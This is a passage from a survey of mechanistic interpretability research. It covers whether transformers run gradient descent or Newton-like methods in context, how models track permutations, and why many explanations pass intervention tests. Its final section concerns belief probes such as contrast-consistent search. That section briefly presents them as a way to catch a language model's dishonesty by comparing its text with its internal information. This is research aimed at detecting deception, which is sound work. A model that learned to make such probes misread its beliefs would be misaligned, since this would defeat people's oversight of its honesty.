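The table shows both methods applied to the example, with η = 0.4 and M starting at 0.4 times the identity matrix. The starting estimate counts as Newton's first step.

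| Step | Gradient descent | Error in each weight | Newton's method | Error in each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.600, 0.400) | 0.6 | (1.600, 0.400) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.640, 0.640) | 0.36 | (0.640, 0.640) | 0.36 |
| 3 | (1.216, 0.784) | 0.216 | (0.870, 0.870) | 0.130 |
| 4 | (0.870, 0.870) | 0.130 | (0.983, 0.983) | 0.017 |
| 5 | (1.078, 0.922) | 0.078 | (1.000, 1.000) | 0.0003 |

Gradient descent multiplies the error by 0.6 at each step, while Newton's method squares it. With this starting point, Newton's method visits exactly the estimates that gradient descent reaches after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. A researcher who found one of these estimates in a network could not tell which method had produced it without measuring how much progress the network makes from one layer to the next.

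The gap widens when S is ill-conditioned, meaning it is much larger in some directions than in others. If the first input were (10, 0) instead of (2, 0), gradient descent with the best fixed step size would need 409 steps to reduce the error to 0.0003, while Newton's method would need nine updates after its starting estimate.

### Matching layers to steps

The first studies mainly compared final answers. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on problems with eight weights. A 16-layer network's predictions closely matched those of least squares, even with fewer than eight examples, when many sets of weights fitted the examples perfectly. With noisy labels, the ridge constant that best matched the network was always the Bayesian one, σ²/τ².

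Networks with one layer were closest to a single step of gradient descent, those with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. But this compares the outputs of separate networks, so it doesn't show how a deep network reaches its answer. To investigate this, Akyürek and colleagues trained probes on the layers of one network. The probes could read v from about layer 7 and the weights from about layer 12. This order doesn't distinguish gradient descent from the direct formula, because both need v before they can produce the weights.

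Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a more specific account of the steps. Starting from zero weights, one gradient step gives w = ηv, so the prediction for a new input x is

η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

A simplified "linear" attention layer can compute exactly this. It compares x with each earlier input and adds up the labels, each scaled in proportion to how well its input matches x. In the example, the layer's output for x = (1, 0) is 0.4 × (2 × 2 + 1 × 0) = 1.6, which is the first weight after one step.

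When they trained a single layer of this kind, its weights matched their construction after a simple rescaling, and it made the same predictions as one gradient step, even on inputs larger than those in training. This match is better evidence than agreement between two accurate answers, because one step leaves large errors and the network made the same errors. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) later proved, in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, that one such layer can do no better than a step of this general type.

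Networks with more layers did better than gradient descent with the same number of steps as layers. They matched a variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues called GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs.

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that deep transformers are closer to Newton's method than to gradient descent. They trained a standard 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 weights, then fitted a new output step to each layer to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. For each layer, they found the number of gradient or Newton steps whose errors were most similar to the network's.

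Between layers 3 and 9, each layer advanced by about three Newton steps. In the later layers, the network's errors also resembled those of gradient descent, but the matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. On problems where S was 100 times larger in some directions than in others, the network still performed like 21 Newton steps, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps.

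These results rule out one plain gradient step per layer, but they don't show that the network uses Newton's update rule. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out one Newton step per layer, but each layer of their trained network covered about three. The number of steps needed to match each layer also grew in proportion to depth for BFGS, another fast method. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that transformers approximate some "second-order" method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

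### Why preconditioning blurs the contrast

Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies each gradient by a matrix A:

w ← w − A(Sw − v)

If A is a multiple of the identity matrix, this is ordinary gradient descent. If A is S⁻¹, this is Newton's method for minimising the error, and a single step from zero gives the exact solution, w = S⁻¹v. The term "preconditioned gradient descent" therefore describes the algorithms on both sides of the dispute unless one says where A comes from.

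Fu and colleagues had an answer to this, because the directions in which S was large in their ill-conditioned problems changed at random from prompt to prompt. No fixed A could therefore suit every prompt, and computing the right A for each one appears to be as hard as solving the problem.

But GD++ adapts to each prompt without computing the inverse directly. Each layer replaces every input x with x − γSx, where S comes from the examples in that prompt. In the two-example problem, γ = 1/7 turns the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1) into (6/7, 0) and (0, 6/7). The new S is equally large in both directions, so one gradient step of the right size removes all the remaining error. A trained network has to use the same γ for every prompt, so it needs several layers to even out the directions.

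Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that GD++ can converge about as fast as Newton's method. Fu and colleagues accept this result and count it in favour of their own view. Fast convergence rules out plain gradient descent, but not GD++, which is both a form of gradient descent and a second-order method.

The rate may also reflect the architecture more than a particular algorithm. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that the predictions of linear-attention networks fell between those of Newton's method and a faster, third-order version. The researchers explain this by counting multiplications. A linear attention layer multiplies three copies of its input, so two layers can produce powers of S up to the ninth. Two steps of Newton's method reach the seventh,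 and two steps of the third-order version the seventeenth. Any algorithm that fully used the layers might fall in the same range. The agreement also broke down on inputs far outside the training range, where the networks no longer followed a linear rule.

### The question in 2026

Researchers still describe these networks in terms of gradient descent. For example, *Context Collapse*, a 2026 work on in-context learning, derives the output of a linear transformer as a series of preconditioned gradient steps. But Hagiwara (2026) writes in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* that the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent is "still unclear", and proposes another candidate.

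Hagiwara's task is to fit the slope and intercept of a line. The slope is C/V, where C is the covariance of inputs and labels and V is the variance of the inputs. Gradient descent approximates this division through repeated multiplication and addition. Many transformers could instead divide directly using layer normalization, a step that divides activations by their standard deviation. If a network used this step to divide by V, the reciprocal of that standard deviation should rise and fall with 1/V.

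The correlation between the two was above 0.9 in only two of ten runs with two-layer networks, and ranged from 0.22 to 0.82 in the others. The first run had a correlation of 0.97 and an average squared error of 0.000058. Four gradient steps with a well-chosen step size had almost the same error, 0.000061, so accuracy could not distinguish the two explanations. Hagiwara doubts that two layers have room for enough gradient steps. For most of the other runs, neither explanation has strong support.

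Unusual inputs may reveal differences that ordinary prompts do not. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes earlier work on adversarial attacks, which alter the examples to cause errors. Attacks designed for one transformer transferred poorly to classical regression algorithms, and even to transformers trained from a different random start. If the transformers all ran the same textbook algorithm, they would share its weaknesses, and the attacks would be expected to transfer better.

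### Four ways to track permutations

In the second task, the candidate algorithms differ in what they compute first as well as in their speed. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to read a series of 100 permutations of three or five objects and to give the product so far after each one. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. They compared four algorithms:

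- The sequential algorithm multiplies in one permutation per layer, so 100 permutations take about 100 layers.
- The parallel algorithm finds the product in a fixed number of layers, however long the series is. Such an algorithm exists for three objects, but theorists do not expect one for five.
- The associative algorithm uses the fact that a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃). The first layer multiplies neighbouring pairs, the second combines pairs into fours, and the third combines fours into eights. Seven layers are enough for 100 permutations.
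- The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the product is even or odd, which is the permutation's sign. This depends only on how many odd permutations the series contains, not on their order, so a few layers can count them in a series of any length. The algorithm then finds the rest of the answer by combining ever longer groups, as the associative algorithm does.

All four algorithms give the same answers, but they predict different results for two kinds of experiment. The first tests whether linear probes can read the product and its parity from each layer. The second, prefix patching, is a form of interchange intervention. Li and colleagues changed only the first permutation in a series, which changes the final product. They then ran the model on the changed series, restored the original activations for the first few positions in one layer, and checked whether the original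 answer came back.

When the associative algorithm composes a series of eight permutations, only the first position carries information about a₀ at the input. After one layer, the final answer draws on the product a₀a₁, stored at the second position. After two layers, it draws on the product stored at the fourth position, and after three, on the one at the eighth. The algorithm therefore predicts that the number of positions one has to restore doubles with each layer.

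| Algorithm | Series whose product a probe can read | Series whose parity a probe can read | Positions to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One permutation longer per layer | The same, or none | One more per layer |
| Parallel | All, after a few layers | All, after a few layers | The whole series, after a few layers |
| Associative | Twice as long per layer | The same, or none | Twice as many per layer |
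| Parity-associative | Twice as long per layer | All, after a few layers | Twice as many per layer if the change keeps the parity; otherwise the whole series, after a few layers |

### What the models had learned

The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative one. In both, the length of the series whose product probes could read grew roughly exponentially with depth. Probes could also read the parity from early layers in the parity-associative group, but only in the final layer or not at all in the associative group. By about the second layer of the parity-associative models, a probe for the product of three-object permutations gave the correct answer a probability of one third. This is expected if the probe could read only the parity, since three of the six permutations are even and three are odd.

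Patching sorted the models into the same groups as probing. The groups differed most clearly on changes that reversed the parity of the answer. The associative models showed the doubling pattern whether or not the parity changed. The parity-associative models also showed it when the parity stayed the same, but when it reversed, their parity was already fixed after the first few layers. Restoring part of the series after that point moved these models towards the original answer but left them with the wrong parity.

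The two groups also differed in ways the table does not cover. Parity-associative models had attention heads that attended mainly to odd permutations, which is necessary for counting them. In one such model for three objects, the strongest of these heads favoured odd permutations at 90% of the series lengths tested, compared with 3% for the strongest head in an associative model. On series longer than those in training, parity-associative models began to get the product wrong while still getting the parity right. Associative models began to get both wrong at the same length, but they usually stayed accurate on longer series than parity-associative models did.

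Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithms. This is unsurprising for the sequential algorithm, because Pythia-160M's 12 layers could have tracked only about the first dozen permutations this way. Learning which of the other two algorithms the model uses is more informative, because both solve the task and fit within the model's depth.

### What decided between the two algorithms

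Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned. Architecture and starting weights also affected the odds, while model size made little difference. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, with or without pretraining. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm when they started from pretrained weights and the parity-associative one when they started from random weights.

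Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Training a model to predict parity before the full task led it to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even in pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models with random weights always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next item in artificial documents whose items followed a few recurring "topics". Training them first on documents with items in random order had no effect.

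Early training often showed which algorithm a model would learn. Models that came to use the parity-associative algorithm first learned the parity for the whole series and only later the product, while the others learned both together.

### Algorithms that nobody listed

The success of these tests depended on the list of candidate algorithms. Earlier researchers had suggested the sequential, parallel and associative algorithms, but Li and colleagues knew of no previous proposal for the parity-associative one. They may have added it after seeing that some models fitted none of the other three. Without it, those models would have looked parallel in one respect and associative in another.

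If a network uses an algorithm that is not among the candidates, testing the candidates can reveal this by ruling them all out, provided that each makes predictions specific enough to be wrong. Choosing the closest match does not reveal this on its own, because some candidate is always closest. Akyürek and colleagues' one-layer networks matched one step of gradient descent better than any other candidate, but the match was still poor.

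Passing every test does not prove that a model uses a particular algorithm. Li and colleagues call their predictions "necessary, but not sufficient", and their parity-associative algorithm does not specify how a model computes the part of the answer that parity does not determine. In models for three objects, the final layers grouped the six permutations into three pairs, each with one even and one odd member. The pairings varied from model to model, so models classed under the same algorithm can encode the permutations differently.

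Vladymyrov and colleagues found an unlisted algorithm more directly. They trained linear transformers on regression prompts with different amounts of noise, and the networks outperformed both GD++ and several versions of ridge regression. Restricting the weights to a simple diagonal form barely reduced performance and left only four numbers per layer. From these numbers, the researchers could see that the networks combined gradient steps with a form of momentum, which carries part of one step over into the next, and shrank their predictions when the labels were noisier.

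## How many algorithms pass an intervention test

Testing four candidate algorithms doesn't show how many others would also have passed. Most networks are too large to search exhaustively, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did so for networks with only a few neurons. They nearly always found more than one explanation that met the usual standards.

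### Every explanation of a tiny network

Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes the XOR of two bits without errors. They explained it in the two ways researchers commonly use.

One way is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit they could make by deleting neurons and connections from a network, and called a circuit perfect if it still gave every correct answer on its own. They then worked forward from the inputs of each perfect circuit to find logic gates that its neurons could be computing. The network contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

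The other way starts from an algorithm. The researchers took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates, mapped the gates to every possible set of neurons, and tested each mapping with interchange interventions. They called a mapping perfect if its IIA was 1, meaning that every swap gave the output the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm, after leaving out any mapping contained in a larger one.

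The intervention test is still much stricter than the circuit method. For another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas of limited depth that build XOR from AND, OR and NOT. Only four had any perfect mappings, 12 in total. The circuit method produced 114,230 interpretations of the same network.

### When do two explanations conflict?

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour by the same method but name different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They try to avoid counting relabelled versions of one explanation as different. In the circuit method, for example, they always use 1 for the higher activations, so that swapping 0 and 1 cannot create a new interpretation. They also count "A and B" and "B and A" as one formula.

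Some of the remaining conflicts are real. In one circuit, a first-layer neuron fits two different gates, depending on the threshold chosen to separate 0 from 1.

| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Line at −0.003 | Line at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | Between the two lines | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | | NAND ("not both") | NOR ("neither") |

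This neuron's activation falls as more of the inputs are 1, so the number of 1s, which has three possible values, would describe it better than either gate. The conflict arises partly because the researchers limited the search to gates with two values.

Other conflicts are smaller than the counts suggest. Two of the four formulas that passed the intervention test are:

(A or B) and not (A and B)
not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

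Two of the four formulas are the same except that their intermediate values are reversed, and both mapped perfectly to the same pairs of neurons. The other two only add redundant steps. All four begin by checking whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is, so the test came closer to identifying a single algorithm than a count of four suggests.

Explanations that differ in location may not conflict either. Two first-layer neurons in this network could each compute "A or B". If both do, an explanation that names one and an explanation that names the other can both be true.

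### Larger networks and more tasks

As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network.

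Training one network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, but did not change clearly after that. The fall is expected, since a network that learns more tasks should have less spare capacity. Language models learn far more tasks than these networks but also have far more neurons, so we cannot tell from these two trends which effect would be larger.

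Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard image dataset. Its first layers were too big to search, but its last layers, with only three neurons each, contained 3,209 perfect circuits. The whole network therefore has at least 3,209 if its first layers contain any perfect circuit. So the problem persists with realistic data, although the part they searched was as small as before.

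### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

These experiments required each variable to correspond to particular neurons. Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, is less restrictive. It treats an algorithm as a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones. The algorithm is an abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's states into values of the variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

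In the version Geiger and colleagues introduced, an alignment map φ turns a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates, and each variable gets its own coordinates. The map must be invertible so that φ⁻¹ can turn the coordinates back into activations after each swap.

Geiger and colleagues used only rotations for φ, but the definition allows any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this much freedom, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

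- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition can fail in networks that discard information, but Sutter and colleagues proved that it almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail when a language model has a very large vocabulary, though earlier research suggests that this is rare.

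### How the proof works

The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. Only countably many activations can occur in a layer, so φ can give each one a different number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input, so one can look up the value of the algorithm's variable from its coordinate alone.

A swap combines one coordinate from the source run with the remaining coordinates from the base run. No ordinary input gives this combination, so the proof can define φ⁻¹ freely on it. The combination identifies both inputs, which together determine the algorithm's answer. The proof defines φ⁻¹ to send the combination to unused activations from which the later layers produce that answer. The third condition ensures there are enough such activations.

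One algorithm for XOR first computes "a or b", then outputs 1 if this is true and the inputs are not both 1. If the base input is (0, 0) and the source input is (0, 1), replacing the base's value of "a or b" with the source's should change the output to 1. The map φ⁻¹ sends this combination to activations that make the network output 1. The four possible inputs form 12 ordered pairs of different inputs, so φ contains a table of 12 answers copied from the algorithm.

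Here the map carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only reads out the result. Sutter and colleagues call this extreme overfitting. Their theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples, so they also tried to train such maps.

### Perfect scores on random language models

For nonlinear maps, they used a type of neural network that is always invertible. They began with the four-object task, in which a network checks whether two pairs both match or both differ. With linear maps, IIA for the two equalities was much lower in the third layer than in the first two. With a nonlinear map, it was nearly perfect in all three, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the type of map. A nonlinear map also reached over 80% IIA on an untrained network.

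However, the rival algorithm that carries the first object's identity forward still scored about 50% with the nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small for this variable, because the activations seem to contain the object's identity. The flexible search therefore rejected this algorithm, but perhaps for a reason unrelated to how the network works.

Their second task was indirect object identification. A model reads a sentence such as "Ann and Ben met in the park, and Ben gave the ball to" and has to continue with "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. The researchers tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

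Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with nonlinear maps, IIA reached 100% in randomly initialized models of every size. In the two smallest models, IIA was lower after training than before.

The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. As the model learned, simpler maps were enough to get a good score.

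This suggests taking the map's complexity into account, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh it against accuracy. Researchers who use probes argued over the same question in 2019 and 2020 and never settled it.

Testing the map on new data is a more practical check. IIA was perfect on new sentences with familiar names, but low when the names had not appeared in the map's training data. The map had apparently learned what to do with particular names, while the proposed algorithm works for any name.

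### A direction the network does not use

One reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, which cannot hold a table of answers like the one in the proof. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable if there is independent reason to think the network encodes the variables linearly. But even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the linear maps too had learned part of the task.

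A linear map can also find a direction that the network never uses. Makelov, Lange and colleagues raised this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). To see how it can happen, suppose that a network copies a number x from input to output using three activations. The first equals x but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, although the output would respond to it if it changed. The third also equals x and carries it to the output:

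output = 2 × second + third

Now suppose that a researcher thinks x lies along the diagonal between the first two activations, and swaps only that direction.

| | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run, x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source run, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base run after the swap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The output changes to 1, as it should if the diagonal stored x. The swap gives the expected output for every pair of inputs, so IIA is perfect. But the third activation, which normally carries x, has not changed. The swap worked by switching on a dormant pathway through the second activation. Swapping the third activation alone would also give perfect IIA, so IIA does not distinguish the two directions.

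In 2024, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied, in Sutter and colleagues' summary, that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how one defines causality. Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the explanations still predict and control the model's behaviour. The two sides overlapped, since Geiger also co-wrote the published version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

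The three-activation example supports both sides. The diagonal works every time for someone who only wants to set the output, but it gives the wrong answer to someone who wants to know how the network copies x. Comparing the swapped activations with ordinary ones would reveal the mistake, because no input makes the second activation 0.5.

Méloux and colleagues think that prediction and control may be enough for some purposes. They compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. They doubt that researchers who want a single explanation can find it by choosing the simplest, because that criterion still left more than one in their experiments. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or testing it against several criteria at once, an idea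 from Vilas and colleagues (2024), who drew on methods from cognitive neuroscience.

### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

One can also ask whether two networks work the same way without specifying how they work. Sun and Toneva (2026) call this interpretive equivalence in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

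The method compares two networks by making variants of each, changing only components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation the same. It then checks whether a variant's activations are closer, up to a linear map, to those of its own original or to those of the other network. If the two networks work the same way, a variant should be closer to each about half the time, which gives a score, called congruity, of 1. If the variants are always closer to their own originals, congruity is 0.

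They tested this on networks whose algorithms they had written by hand and therefore knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two count the numbers. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01.

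On indirect object identification, average congruity was 0.73 among GPT-2 models and 0.92 among Pythia models, but only 0.13 between the two families. Earlier circuit studies likewise found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could therefore study a small Pythia model in place of a large one.

The method doesn't need a list of candidate algorithms, but it still needs a circuit to show which components it can safely change, and Méloux and colleagues found many perfect circuits in a single network. It also relies on linear similarity, which Lampinen and colleagues found can depend more on how easy a feature is than on whether two networks compute the same things.

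### Uniqueness in pretrained models

Although nobody can list every explanation of a language model, researchers can test every part of a particular one. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* after the interpretability company Goodfire published an example involving a riddle about the film *The Lion King*. A large model correctly answered "Scar", but after Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect.

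Yavuz used smaller models and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character, where the model has to identify Simba and then Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This usually made the model rank the intermediate answer, here "Simba", above the final one. Overwriting random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

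| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions where two non-overlapping subsets each did so | Smallest subset that worked for *The Lion King* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 | 4 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 | 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 neurons |

In 17 of 28 cases, two researchers could have named entirely different neurons and both passed the test. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so if a model only slightly preferred the right answer, either half of a single group could be enough to change its answer. Two non-overlapping subsets therefore do not show that a model contained two mechanisms. Such subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model was less confident and for 4 of the 13 on which it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

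A group of neurons can pass several checks without carrying the relevant information. Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%. The effect was similar on new questions, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same whatever the question, so there was no sign that they stored anything about a particular city.

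### The analyst's choices

Two researchers can also reach different conclusions using the same software with different settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures how often this happens. Mahale's motive was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit would be poor documentation if a second analyst would have reported a different one.

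Mahale searched for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, varying seven choices, such as how to disable components and how to measure the effect. Every option came from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. The table shows how often two combinations led to different claims, and how often random circuits of the same sizes did.

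| Comparison | Circuits found by the software | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Pairs with the same measure of the effect | 59.4% | not reported |
| Pairs of circuits of equal size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Pairs of equal size, with size left out of the claim | 27.1% | 38.2% |

The most common claim was that the behaviour occurs in the early layers, and the second most common was that it occurs in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Whether one circuit got a sentence right barely predicted whether another would, so the circuits did not seem to be interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

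The 73.2% overstates how many good explanations there are. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, and about a third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. The smallest circuits were right about half the time, close to guessing between the two names. They would have failed Méloux and colleagues' test, which required a circuit to reproduce every answer. The 27.1% is a fairer measure of disagreement about where the behaviour lies, although it also includes weak circuits and comes from one task and one small model.

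### Treating explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that researchers treat such explanations as estimates, with the safeguards used in statistics. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The perfect IIA of random Pythia models is a similar reason for caution.

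In this framework, a researcher specifies which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure errors. For an interchange experiment, the questions are what happens after each swap, the allowed explanations are the possible alignments, and IIA is 1 minus the average error. The explanation is identifiable if only one has the lowest error, counting explanations as the same if they differ only in ways the researcher has agreed to ignore. Otherwise, the researcher should report all the explanations that tie for the lowest error.

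The framework separates two reasons why several explanations may fit. The first is that the data may be too weak to distinguish them. The main remedy is then to allow fewer explanations, for example by limiting the alignment map. The second is that the network may have several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, like the two neurons that could both stand for "A or B". The remedy is then to ask more questions, usually through more specific interventions. Asking fewer questions does not help, because an explanation that is correct on every question is also correct on any subset of them.

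*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends repeating each analysis on networks that should not contain the proposed mechanism, such as copies with random weights. This can take little compute, since 20 copies are enough for a significance test at the usual 5% level. If a type of alignment map reaches 100% on those copies, the same score on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

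Some researchers believe that each network implements one true algorithm. The framework is compatible with this view, but finding that algorithm still requires evidence that excludes the other candidates.

Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and what supports it. They also want authors to list their assumptions in a separate section, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. For an alignment search, one such assumption is that the search found a real correspondence and did not create one, which a high IIA does not test.

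Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a separate section on assumptions, although six discussed some of their assumptions. Eight relied fully or partly on a score such as IIA without separately stating what would make it evidence for the causal claim. Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 papers in a larger sample had such a section. That result is much weaker evidence, because the people who classified those papers read only abstracts and basic details such as titles, where the section would not appear.

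## Truth and its rivals: what a belief probe has found

Researchers also use probes to find out what a language model "believes". If this worked, people could catch some kinds of dishonesty by comparing the model's text with the information inside the model. Researchers usually collect statements whose truth or falsity nobody disputes, run them through the model and fit a linear probe to the labels "true" and "false".

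An accurate probe may be reading truth or another property that agrees with truth on the test statements. Suppose a person named Alice thinks the Moon landings were fake.

| Statement | Is it true? | Would most people say so? | Does Alice think so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penguins can fly | No | No | No |
| Humans have walked on the Moon | Yes | Yes | No |
| The colour red makes bulls angry | No | Yes | Yes |

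A probe trained and tested on statements like the first two could have learned to predict any of the three columns. Only statements like the last two can distinguish the columns, just as only inputs with b = 1 can distinguish a from a XOR b.

### A search without labels

Labels also limit a belief probe to questions that people can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs none, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and works as follows:

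1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Collect the model's activations for both texts. Subtract the average over all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". This removes the overall difference between texts that end in "Yes" and texts that end in "No".
3. Train a linear probe to turn the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ that the "No" text is true.

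Training minimises this loss, averaged over the questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that keeps the first term at zero by assigning 0.5 to every answer. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. A probe that assigns 1 to one answer and 0 to the other has a loss of zero.

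The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "yes", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS still reached 83.8%.

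Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model other than truth would be this consistent.

### Other features with the same loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Suppose the questions ask whether film reviews are positive or negative, and someone adds the word "Shed" or "Banana" at random to the end of each review. The table gives p⁺ and p⁻ for three probes, where p⁺ is now the probability for the text that calls the review positive.

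| Review | Added word | Probe for the review | Probe for the word | Probe for the XOR of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Shed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Positive | Banana | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Negative | Shed | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Negative | Banana | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Each pair contains a 1 and a 0, so all three probes have a loss of zero on every question. Only the first has anything to do with whether the reviews are positive.

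A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Swapping any probe's two probabilities on some of the questions leaves its loss unchanged. For example, the loss is 0.01 whether the probe gives 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. Choosing which questions to swap can therefore turn a probe for truth into a probe for the XOR of truth with any other feature, or for that feature alone. Farquhar and colleagues proved this for a corrected version of the loss, because the original slightly favours low probabilities.

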